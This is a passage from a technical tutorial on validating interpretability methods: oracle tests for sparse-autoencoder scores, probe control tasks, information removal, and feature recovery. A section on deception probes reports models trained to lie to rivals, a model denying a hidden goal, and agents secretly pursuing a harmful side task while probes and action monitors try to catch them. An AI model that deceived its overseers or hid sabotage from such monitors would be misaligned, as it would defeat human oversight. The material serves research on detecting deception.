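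### Choosing a score that can fail

Some scores are the same whether a claim is true or false. At one point trim_qewas found that neurons were active about 47% of the time on average and concluded that they behaved like coin flips. In fact, at least three quarters of the neurons in the last layer were almost always on or almost always off, and the average would have been close to one half either way.

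The researcher should also decide in advance how to combine results from different networks. One family of corrections reduced the total error across all the networks by 6.2%, but a few networks with very large errors dominated that total. The median network's error fell by 0.2%, and half the networks got worse.

A threshold should concern what the method can achieve rather than the resources it needs. Ideas that trim_qewas had rejected as too resource-intensive kept coming back whenever the resource estimates changed, one of them three times. In another case, the resources needed for a calculation fell by a factor of a million, but the idea stayed rejected because it could still offer at most a 2% improvement. If the threshold comes from a leaderboard or a competing method, the researcher should also record its date.

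### A template

The template below works for any method. The example applies it to a system that labels neurons, using both planted ground truth and oracle substitution. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Method, data, what it should find, how well | From 20 passages on which a neuron fires, the system writes a label that lets a second model predict firing on new passages with 90% accuracy, if the neuron follows a simple rule |
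| Difficulty removed | What makes real use hard | Nobody knows what a real neuron responds to |
| Design | What the test grants | 100 artificial neurons with known rules, such as "fires if the passage names a month" |
| Excuse left | What supporters could still object | Real neurons may follow rules of another kind |
| Oracle | The same procedure with the true value | The second model receives the true rule; if it scores below 95%, repair the test first |
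| Floor | A control that can't have the property | Labels shuffled among the neurons; about 50% expected |
| Score | Measure and way of averaging | Share of correct predictions, with equal numbers of firing and silent passages, averaged over neurons |
| Thresholds | Failure, pass and inconclusive range | Below 75%; 90% or more; anything between |
| Ends of the scale | Known results to reproduce | A program that applies the rule exactly gets 100%; the unmodified system repeats its earlier score |
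| Refitting | What to adjust after substitution, and on which data | The second model's instructions, adjusted separately for labels and true rules on 20 extra neurons |
| Results to show together | Oracle, method and floor | All three scores for each type of rule |
| Scope | What a failure would rule out | This system with these two models, on rules of this kind, as of the test date |

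## Checking that a perfect method would get the top score

Some metrics score a wrong answer above the right one. A method can then lose points by getting closer to the truth, so neither a low nor a high score shows whether it worked. Before testing any method, researchers can catch this fault by scoring the true answer and checking that it gets the top score.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight scores for sparse autoencoders into a suite that became the field's standard. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of that paper, published an audit of six of the scores. The audit tested whether each score stays the same across repeated measurements, rises as an autoencoder trains, and agrees with the truth on synthetic data. Two scores, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), did so badly that Chanin advises against using them. *Representational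 Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, a paper from November 2026, still uses both.

### The autoencoders and the oracle

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, from 15 to 45 active latents on average. The audit assumes that each autoencoder's 4,096 latents learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The other 12,288 features serve as a negative control, because an autoencoder shouldn't get credit for features it has no latents for.

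The planted features give two measures of true quality. One is the recovery score described earlier, based on how well latents align with true directions. The other, F1, compares when a latent fires with when its best-matching feature is on, and penalizes both false alarms and misses. The oracle gets 1.0 on both.

The floor includes the controls with random weights and shuffled directions, as well as a second random autoencoder whose threshold is tuned so that about 25 latents fire at a time, as in a trained autoencoder.

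### What the three scores compute

Sparse probing measures whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. To test for French, for example, the tester averages each latent over each text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between French texts and others. The tester then trains a logistic probe to classify texts from those k latents alone, and the probe's accuracy on new texts is the score. If a single latent represents French, k = 1 should be enough.

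SCR and TPP come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. SCR measures whether removing a few latents can stop a probe from relying on an irrelevant cue. In one task, the probe should distinguish professors from nurses, and the cue is gender:

1. Train a probe on biographies of male professors and female nurses only. Either profession or gender gives the right answer here, and the probe learns to use both.
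2. Train a separate probe for gender, with weights w. Give each latent the attribution (w·d)(m₁ − m₀), where d is the latent's direction and m₁ and m₀ are its average strengths in men's and women's biographies.
3. Select the N latents with the largest attributions, ignoring the sign, and subtract their contributions from the activation.
4. Without retraining the first probe, test it on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

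The score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_unbiased − A_before)

where A_unbiased is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the profession. If the biased probe gets 70% right before the removal and 80% after it, and the unbiased probe gets 95%, SCR is 0.10 / 0.25, or 0.4.

TPP needs no misleading cue. The tester trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, and finds the N latents that contribute most to each probe. Let Dᵢⱼ be the drop in the accuracy of probe j after the tester removes the latents for class i. Then

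TPP = average of Dᵢᵢ − average of Dᵢⱼ for i ≠ j

If removing the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 on average, that class contributes 0.15. A high score means that each class has its own latents.

Chanin built a synthetic version of each score by replacing professions and languages with planted features. Sparse probing used 92 questions, TPP used 60 groups of four related features, and SCR used 9 to 12 pairs of features, depending on the seed.

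### How the scores compared with the truth

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true recovery across the 35 trained autoencoders. A value of 1 means both put the autoencoders in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
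| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At N = 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR looks respectable, but this is the score on which 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders outranked the oracle. At N = 50 and above, better autoencoders tended to score worse. (The main results in the SAEBench paper used N = 20, where the correlation was still positive.)

The fixed value of N may be part of the reason. If an autoencoder has one latent for gender and N = 10, the tester also removes nine other latents, and the score falls if some of them help to identify the profession. An autoencoder that spreads gender over ten latents would lose only gender. At N = 500, the tester removes about an eighth of all the latents. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues called the choice of N an open problem, because nobody knows how many latents a good autoencoder should have for a concept.

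TPP had almost no relation to recovery at N = 10. It also correlated more strongly with recovery on the negative-control features (0.42, 0.75 and 0.71 at the three settings). This suggests that it partly measures how features mix instead of how well the autoencoder separates them.

Sparse probing tracked true recovery much better, but it saturated when the probe used 16 latents to detect single features, giving the near-identical scores above 0.99 mentioned earlier. When the probe had the harder task of detecting a combination, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both on", the correlation with recovery at 16 latents rose from 0.49 to 0.87.

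### Damaged autoencoders on a real model

Chanin also damaged an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The table includes RAVEL, which measures how well one fact can be edited without changing others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. Sparse probing uses five latents here, and SCR and TPP remove ten.

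| Score | Trained | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the directions didn't change the results for sparse probing or automated labels. Both depend only on when the latents fire, so a good result on either can't support a claim about directions. The random autoencoder also shows that the floor for sparse probing is about 0.74, far above the 0.5 a reader might expect from guessing.

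SCR clearly passes this check, although it failed the oracle check. A tester who used only damaged controls would have preferred SCR to sparse probing. Chanin counts TPP as passing too, but the gap of 0.042 is weak evidence because the trained autoencoder's TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

### Scores that fall during training

A good score should rise as an autoencoder trains. Chanin followed four autoencoders through 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training on Gemma 2 2B. TPP fell for all four at N = 50 and above, and SCR fell for two even at N = 10.

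In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that both scores rose on average during training, and took this as a sign that the scores worked. This is compatible with Chanin's result, because SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million tokens of the 2024 training runs, and Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million. The early rise shows that SCR can distinguish a trained autoencoder from a nearly untrained one, which is much easier than distinguishing a good one from a better one.

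### The smallest reliable difference

Even a valid score varies between runs, because a new random seed changes things like which examples are chosen and how the probe is trained. Chanin measured this reseed noise by computing each score five times on the same autoencoder.

Suppose each result is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The error variances of two independent runs add up, so the difference between their results has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If σ were known, 95% of the differences between two equally good autoencoders would fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ.

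In practice the tester has only an estimate, s, from five runs. Such an estimate is rough: the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 0.6s to 2.9s. To allow for this, the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom replaces 1.96 with 2.776. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs is then

Δ = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, so Δ is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. If one autoencoder scores 0.722 and another 0.740, the difference is smaller than Δ, so a single run of each doesn't show which is better.

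| Score | Mean | s | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The most reliable score in the audit was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its probes by cross-validation.

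Noise makes saturation worse. An autoencoder that scores above 0.99 has less than 0.01 left to gain. If the noise were similar to that of five-latent probing on the real model, where Δ is 0.012, a single run couldn't show that a perfect autoencoder was better than this one.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs per autoencoder, it becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than the audit's own formula implies. For sparse probing with one latent, five runs reduce the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.013.

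These thresholds apply to two particular autoencoders. To show that one training method is better than another, researchers also need to train several autoencoders with each method. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. On SCR at N = 10, a different variant scored best for each seed.

### What the audit could not test

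Chanin couldn't test automated labels on the synthetic data because it contains no text. RAVEL couldn't be tested on that data either, because RAVEL needs a real language model whose answers can change. Both scores were fairly steady on the real model (for RAVEL, this applies to the version in the table above), but steady results can still be wrong.

For RAVEL, a supervised reference provides a partial check. In SAEBench, a method trained on the attributes themselves reached 0.87, compared with about 0.70 for the autoencoders in the audit. This shows that higher scores are possible, but not that a perfect autoencoder would come first.

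To check a score for labels, a tester can start with a correct label and spoil it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes two such tests. One removes some of the correct positive examples, and the other marks additional examples as positive when they aren't. A sound score should fall in both cases, but most of the scores in the paper failed at least one test. For example, suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 1,000 passages, and a spoiled label marks those 10 and 10 others as positive. Half of the label's positives are wrong, yet its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, and its recall stays at 100%.

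The synthetic results also depend on the data. When Chanin changed how often the features fired or how much their strengths varied, the correlation between SCR at N = 10 and recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### A procedure for testing the score

1. Score the oracle at least five times, at every setting that the final results will use. Calculate s and the smallest reliable difference.
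2. Score several degraded oracles, each with an error that real methods make. For an autoencoder, merge two true features into one latent, split one feature among several latents, or shuffle some of the directions.
3. Score a random control of the same size and sparsity. Its score may be far from zero, or surprisingly close to that of a trained method. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes autoencoders, trained with limited computing power, whose reconstruction seemed to have converged. The similarity between directions learned from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.
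4. Require the oracle to beat every degraded oracle, and every degraded oracle to beat the random control, by more than the smallest reliable difference. If a degraded oracle ties with the intact one, the score can't detect that error, so either leave it out of the claim or change the score. If a degraded oracle wins, discard the score.
5. Add the existing methods to the comparison. If one of them outranks the oracle, discard the score. If the best of them is too close to the oracle to tell apart, make the questions harder before testing anything new.

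## Testing claims about probes

Once researchers have a sound score, they can test the method itself. They use probes to support three claims, each with its own best case: that a probe can read a property from the activations, that the network uses the property, and that the probe will detect the property in new situations.

| Claim | Best case | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the property | Many correct labels, and test examples of the same kind as the training examples | Reading it with that type of probe, at that layer and token position, from that much data |
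| The network uses the property | Removal of the property and nothing else | Reliance on the removed form of the property, from that layer onward, for the behavior measured |
| The probe works in new situations | Clean training examples and one known change | That this probe, with its training data, can cope with that change |

### What a failed probe refutes

Many probing papers report AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property gets a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

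A logistic probe for lies that is trained on thousands of correctly labeled examples may still score 0.5 on new examples of the same kind because the network represents lying at another layer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play a game in which they should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, a probe for the true value stayed at chance through layer 16, but probes at deeper layers reached 0.87 and 0.96 in two evaluations. The token position matters too, because when a model that reads from left to right processes an early word, it can't yet represent a fact that the text gives only later.

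A probe can also fail because it is the wrong type. Suppose a network stores two independent features, each on half the time, and the property is present when exactly one of them is on. Every linear score built from these two features has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but a small neural network could detect the property perfectly.

A probe may also have too few training examples. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measured how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remains after a probe reads a vector for that word. For Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with vectors from BERT, a language model that takes context into account, but only 0.23 bits with simpler vectors that are the same in every sentence. In principle a BERT vector identifies its word, so it can't hold less information than the simpler one. The probe missed some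 of that information, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data.

### Labeled probes as a ceiling

Labels are hardest to get where probes would be most useful, for example on questions that no person can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a direction for truth without labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It turns each yes-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". A probe gives these statements probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes the average of

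(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with a ceiling, a logistic probe trained on correct labels from the same dataset. Across five models and ten datasets, the logistic probe averaged 83.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 67.2% for the models' own answers. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' answers and the ceiling. Both probes read the same activations, so missing information can't explain why CCS scored 12.5 points lower.

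This ceiling is only an estimate. The labeled probe had at most 600 training questions per dataset, and a better probe might have scored higher. CCS finds a direction but doesn't determine which end means "true", so the researchers used the test labels to pick the end that scored higher. A random direction can score surprisingly well with the same help, so a fair floor should be measured that way too.

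Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) gave their random probes this kind of help in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They tested probes on 96 "quirky" models, which they made by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. Each was trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a known, systematic error when the name is Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

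In the hardest test, probes trained on Alice's easy questions had to find the correct answers to Bob's hard ones. The score was the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

(A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, an AUROC of 0.87, and one trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts set the floor, 0.53. The best probe had labels for Alice's easy questions and scored 0.79, recovering 0.26 of the 0.34 gap, or about three quarters. CCS recovered 54%.

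A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98.4%, so nearly all the information was still available when the models gave wrong answers. CCS is attractive because it needs no labels, so it can also be trained on Bob's questions. But when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, the share it recovered fell to 15%.

The share becomes meaningless when the floor and ceiling are close together. For a dataset about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, and CCS's share was −6.68.

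*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer label-free method that matches or exceeds human supervision, while CCS still falls well short of supervised methods. The newer method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Its success shows that the weak results of CCS did not rule out learning without labels.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too easy. They tested CCS and other methods on data with difficulties likely in real use, with a probe trained on labels as the ceiling and a random probe as the floor. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a math problem, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage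 points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how CCS can go wrong in such cases. CCS first removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". It then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, but this difference may be someone's opinion instead.

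When at most 1% of the training examples were malicious computer commands, almost no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling them from safe ones. The exception was a probe that Canavan and colleagues had trained on labeled comparisons of numbers. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

### How a probe can pass without reading much

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a powerful probe can learn a task from its own training labels, so a high score may reveal little about the network. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has the same random tag wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so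 the probe has to memorize them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

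The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large neural network learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that it relied less on recognizing individual words when it used the second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

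Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes score higher than this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

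A probe can have low selectivity for reasons other than its own capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses a pretrained language model and reached 74% on random tags. This control suggested that it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The pretrained model could apparently learn the random task itself, so the score didn't measure only the probe's capacity. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

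They also raise a more basic problem, which follows from the data-processing inequality:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Applying a fixed calculation to a sentence can reduce its mutual information with a property, such as a word's part of speech, but can't increase it. A network's activations are the result of such a calculation, so even an ideal probe can't find more information about the property in them than the sentence contained.

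If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations determine the sentence. An ideal probe would then do equally well on the activations and on the raw text, so its success would provide no information about what the network had learned.

In this sense, activations that record the digits of a large number also contain its prime factors, although no simple probe could read them. Researchers usually want to know how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and leave a precise definition to future work. Until there is one, researchers who make claims about ease of extraction should at least report the type of probe and the amount of training data, and they should test an untrained network as a baseline.

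### Testing use by removing information

A network may ignore information that a probe can read. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process until new probes did little better than always guessing the most common answer. For a direction w of length 1, each removal replaces the activation h with

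h′ = h − (w·h)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h is 2 and h′ is h − 2w = (0.8, −0.6). After this projection, the same probe gets 0 from every activation.

Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing an equal number of random directions as a control left it at 90%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information did not reduce word prediction accuracy. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property affected word prediction, though six is a small number for a correlation.

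The finding about phrases applies only to that layer and to a task in which BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, removing information about where phrases begin reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for the control. BERT might also use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer.

These tests depend on removing the property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this can fail even in a best case. They assume the property has its own separate features, which are enough for a linear probe to classify every example correctly, and prove that the probe will still use other features if those also separate the examples closest to its boundary.

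For example, let the first coordinate represent gender and the second profession. The examples closest to the boundary are (1, 1) for one gender and (−1, −1) for the other. A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates them correctly, with each example at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If the probe uses both coordinates equally, the distance is about 1.41. Training favors the larger distance, so the probe learns the mixed direction, and removing that direction also damages the information about profession.

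Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They also tried LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations much less. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal. Grammatical roles are labels such as "subject".

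| Experiment | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical roles, 2020 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical roles, repeated in 2025 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical roles, LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Parts of speech, 2020 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Parts of speech, repeated in 2025 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Parts of speech, LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the repeat experiment, removing information about grammatical roles with the original method did less damage than removing random directions, so the result was no evidence that the model used that information. Removing it with LEACE did provide evidence, but accuracy fell by only 7 points, compared with 87 in 2020. Most of the damage in 2020 apparently came from losing other information.

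A removal method can also remove too little. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores each method on completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (here, how well it preserves other properties). Leaving the activations unchanged is perfectly selective but removes nothing, so the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Even complete linear removal can leave a nonlinear form of the property that the network still uses.

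### Whether deception probes transfer

A lie detector has to work on lies unlike those in its training data. Jayabahu cites an early success from 2025, when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception.

Other probes have failed after much smaller changes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4. On negated versions of the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, ranking false statements above true ones, while probes from the middle layers did well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the type of data they had trained on, but those trained on one type of lie scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true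 and false statements.

Jayabahu's game shows how a probe could score far below 0.5 even if the model hasn't hidden the truth. When the model talks to an ally, the answer it should give is the true bit, so a probe trained only on these cases could be tracking either the truth or the required answer. When the model talks to a rival, it should give the opposite bit, so a probe that tracks the required answer gets the true bit wrong.

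One model in the experiment had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the true bit in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing from the activations. The second probe did have about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit openly, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe could find a belief the model had formed itself.

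More tests on clean examples might not have revealed the problem. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Successful transfer can mislead too. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history. Each topic had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

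Results also vary with the kind of deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares fabrication, exaggeration and omission, and finds that none is consistently the easiest to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) finds that the system prompt used to create the training data explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. Choosing a single probe for every kind of deception improved AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108, the most that matching probes to kinds of deception could have gained.

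Broader training data seems to help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on every type of data did well on each. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) went further in *Telling FIBS*, assembling 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them containing a statement the model should know is false. They trained probes on about 153,000 of these, then tested the probes on AI agents secretly carrying out a harmful side task. After each step, they asked the agent a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

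The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. This is the strongest evidence so far that deception probes can transfer, but the agents were following instructions to pursue the side task, and unprompted sabotage might look different. The researchers also used a more specific question for the second set because more general ones produced false alarms in long runs.

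In another test, two models denied having a hidden goal in the same words. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, so nobody could have told from the text which was which. A probe could still succeed without violating the data-processing inequality, because activations depend on the model's weights as well as the text. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting, but their result ruled out only the probes they had tried, not better-trained ones.

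Even these error rates could be too high for routine monitoring. Suppose 100 of 100,000 denials are lies. The probe would catch 94 of them and also flag 2,997 honest denials, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

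## Testing whether sparse autoencoders recover known features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder has to find features without labels, so its best-case test uses data whose features the experimenter already knows. Researchers have built such tests from artificial activations, as in *SynthSAEBench*, and from a small real model on a task simple enough to label completely.

### Two ways to score recovery

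The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the recovery score described earlier, the average alignment between latents and true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate it from cosines. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For N true directions w and L learned directions d, all of length 1, the score is

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |dⱼ · wᵢ|

The sum is over one-to-one pairs of latents and features, chosen to make the total as large as possible. Suppose there are two latents and two features. The latents have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the first feature, and 0.2 and 0.3 with the second. Only one latent can be paired with the first feature, so the largest total is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and dividing by two gives a score of 0.6.

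F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times. Precision, P, is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is really on. Recall, R, is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a feature is on for 100 inputs and the latent fires on 120, including 90 of those 100, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is about 0.82. Unlike MCC, F1 doesn't require one-to-one pairs, so two latents that track the same feature can both get a high F1.

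MCC and F1 can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more, the learned directions became more accurate, which raised MCC, but F1 fell for every architecture because weak signals are hard to distinguish from interference. Latents that fire too often also lower F1 but not MCC, which is why Chanin found that the two scores peak at different levels of sparsity.

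### The results on SynthSAEBench

Autoencoder architectures differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents small.

| Architecture | How it limits the active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | Adds a penalty on the sum of the latents |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents for each input |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next |
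| JumpReLU | Sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK, but also trains the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activation on their own |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested all of these except TopK. They gave each autoencoder 4,096 latents and trained it on 200 million artificial activations, using five random seeds at each sparsity level. The most common features were on in up to 40% of the activations and the rarest in about 0.05%. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belonged to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be on only if "dog" is on too.

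The Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. Logistic probes, the supervised reference, averaged 0.974. Allowing more latents to fire raised the autoencoders' recall but lowered their precision, and no setting brought F1 close to 1.

Part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may come from the scoring. For each probe, the researchers tried 499 thresholds and kept the one with the best F1 on separate data, but they counted a latent as firing whenever it was above zero. A latent that often fires faintly at the wrong time would also score higher with a tuned threshold. The probes also covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, while the researchers scored each latent against the feature it matched best.

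Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most architectures reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed them better, even as their MCC and F1 fell. They choose latents one after another, which apparently lets them use the overlaps to reconstruct the part of an activation that earlier latents missed, without learning the directions that produced it.

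Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. For most architectures, reconstruction improved while F1 fell slightly. In both cases, reconstruction error would have been a misleading basis for choosing an autoencoder.

### A simpler test with a more extreme result

Korznikov and colleagues removed the hierarchies and correlations. Each artificial activation had 100 dimensions and contained, on average, 20 of 3,200 independent features. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This threshold is demanding, because 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would almost certainly recover no features.

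In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000.

| Architecture | Equal frequencies | Varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features occurred equally often, the three failing architectures still explained roughly two thirds of the variance in the activations. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

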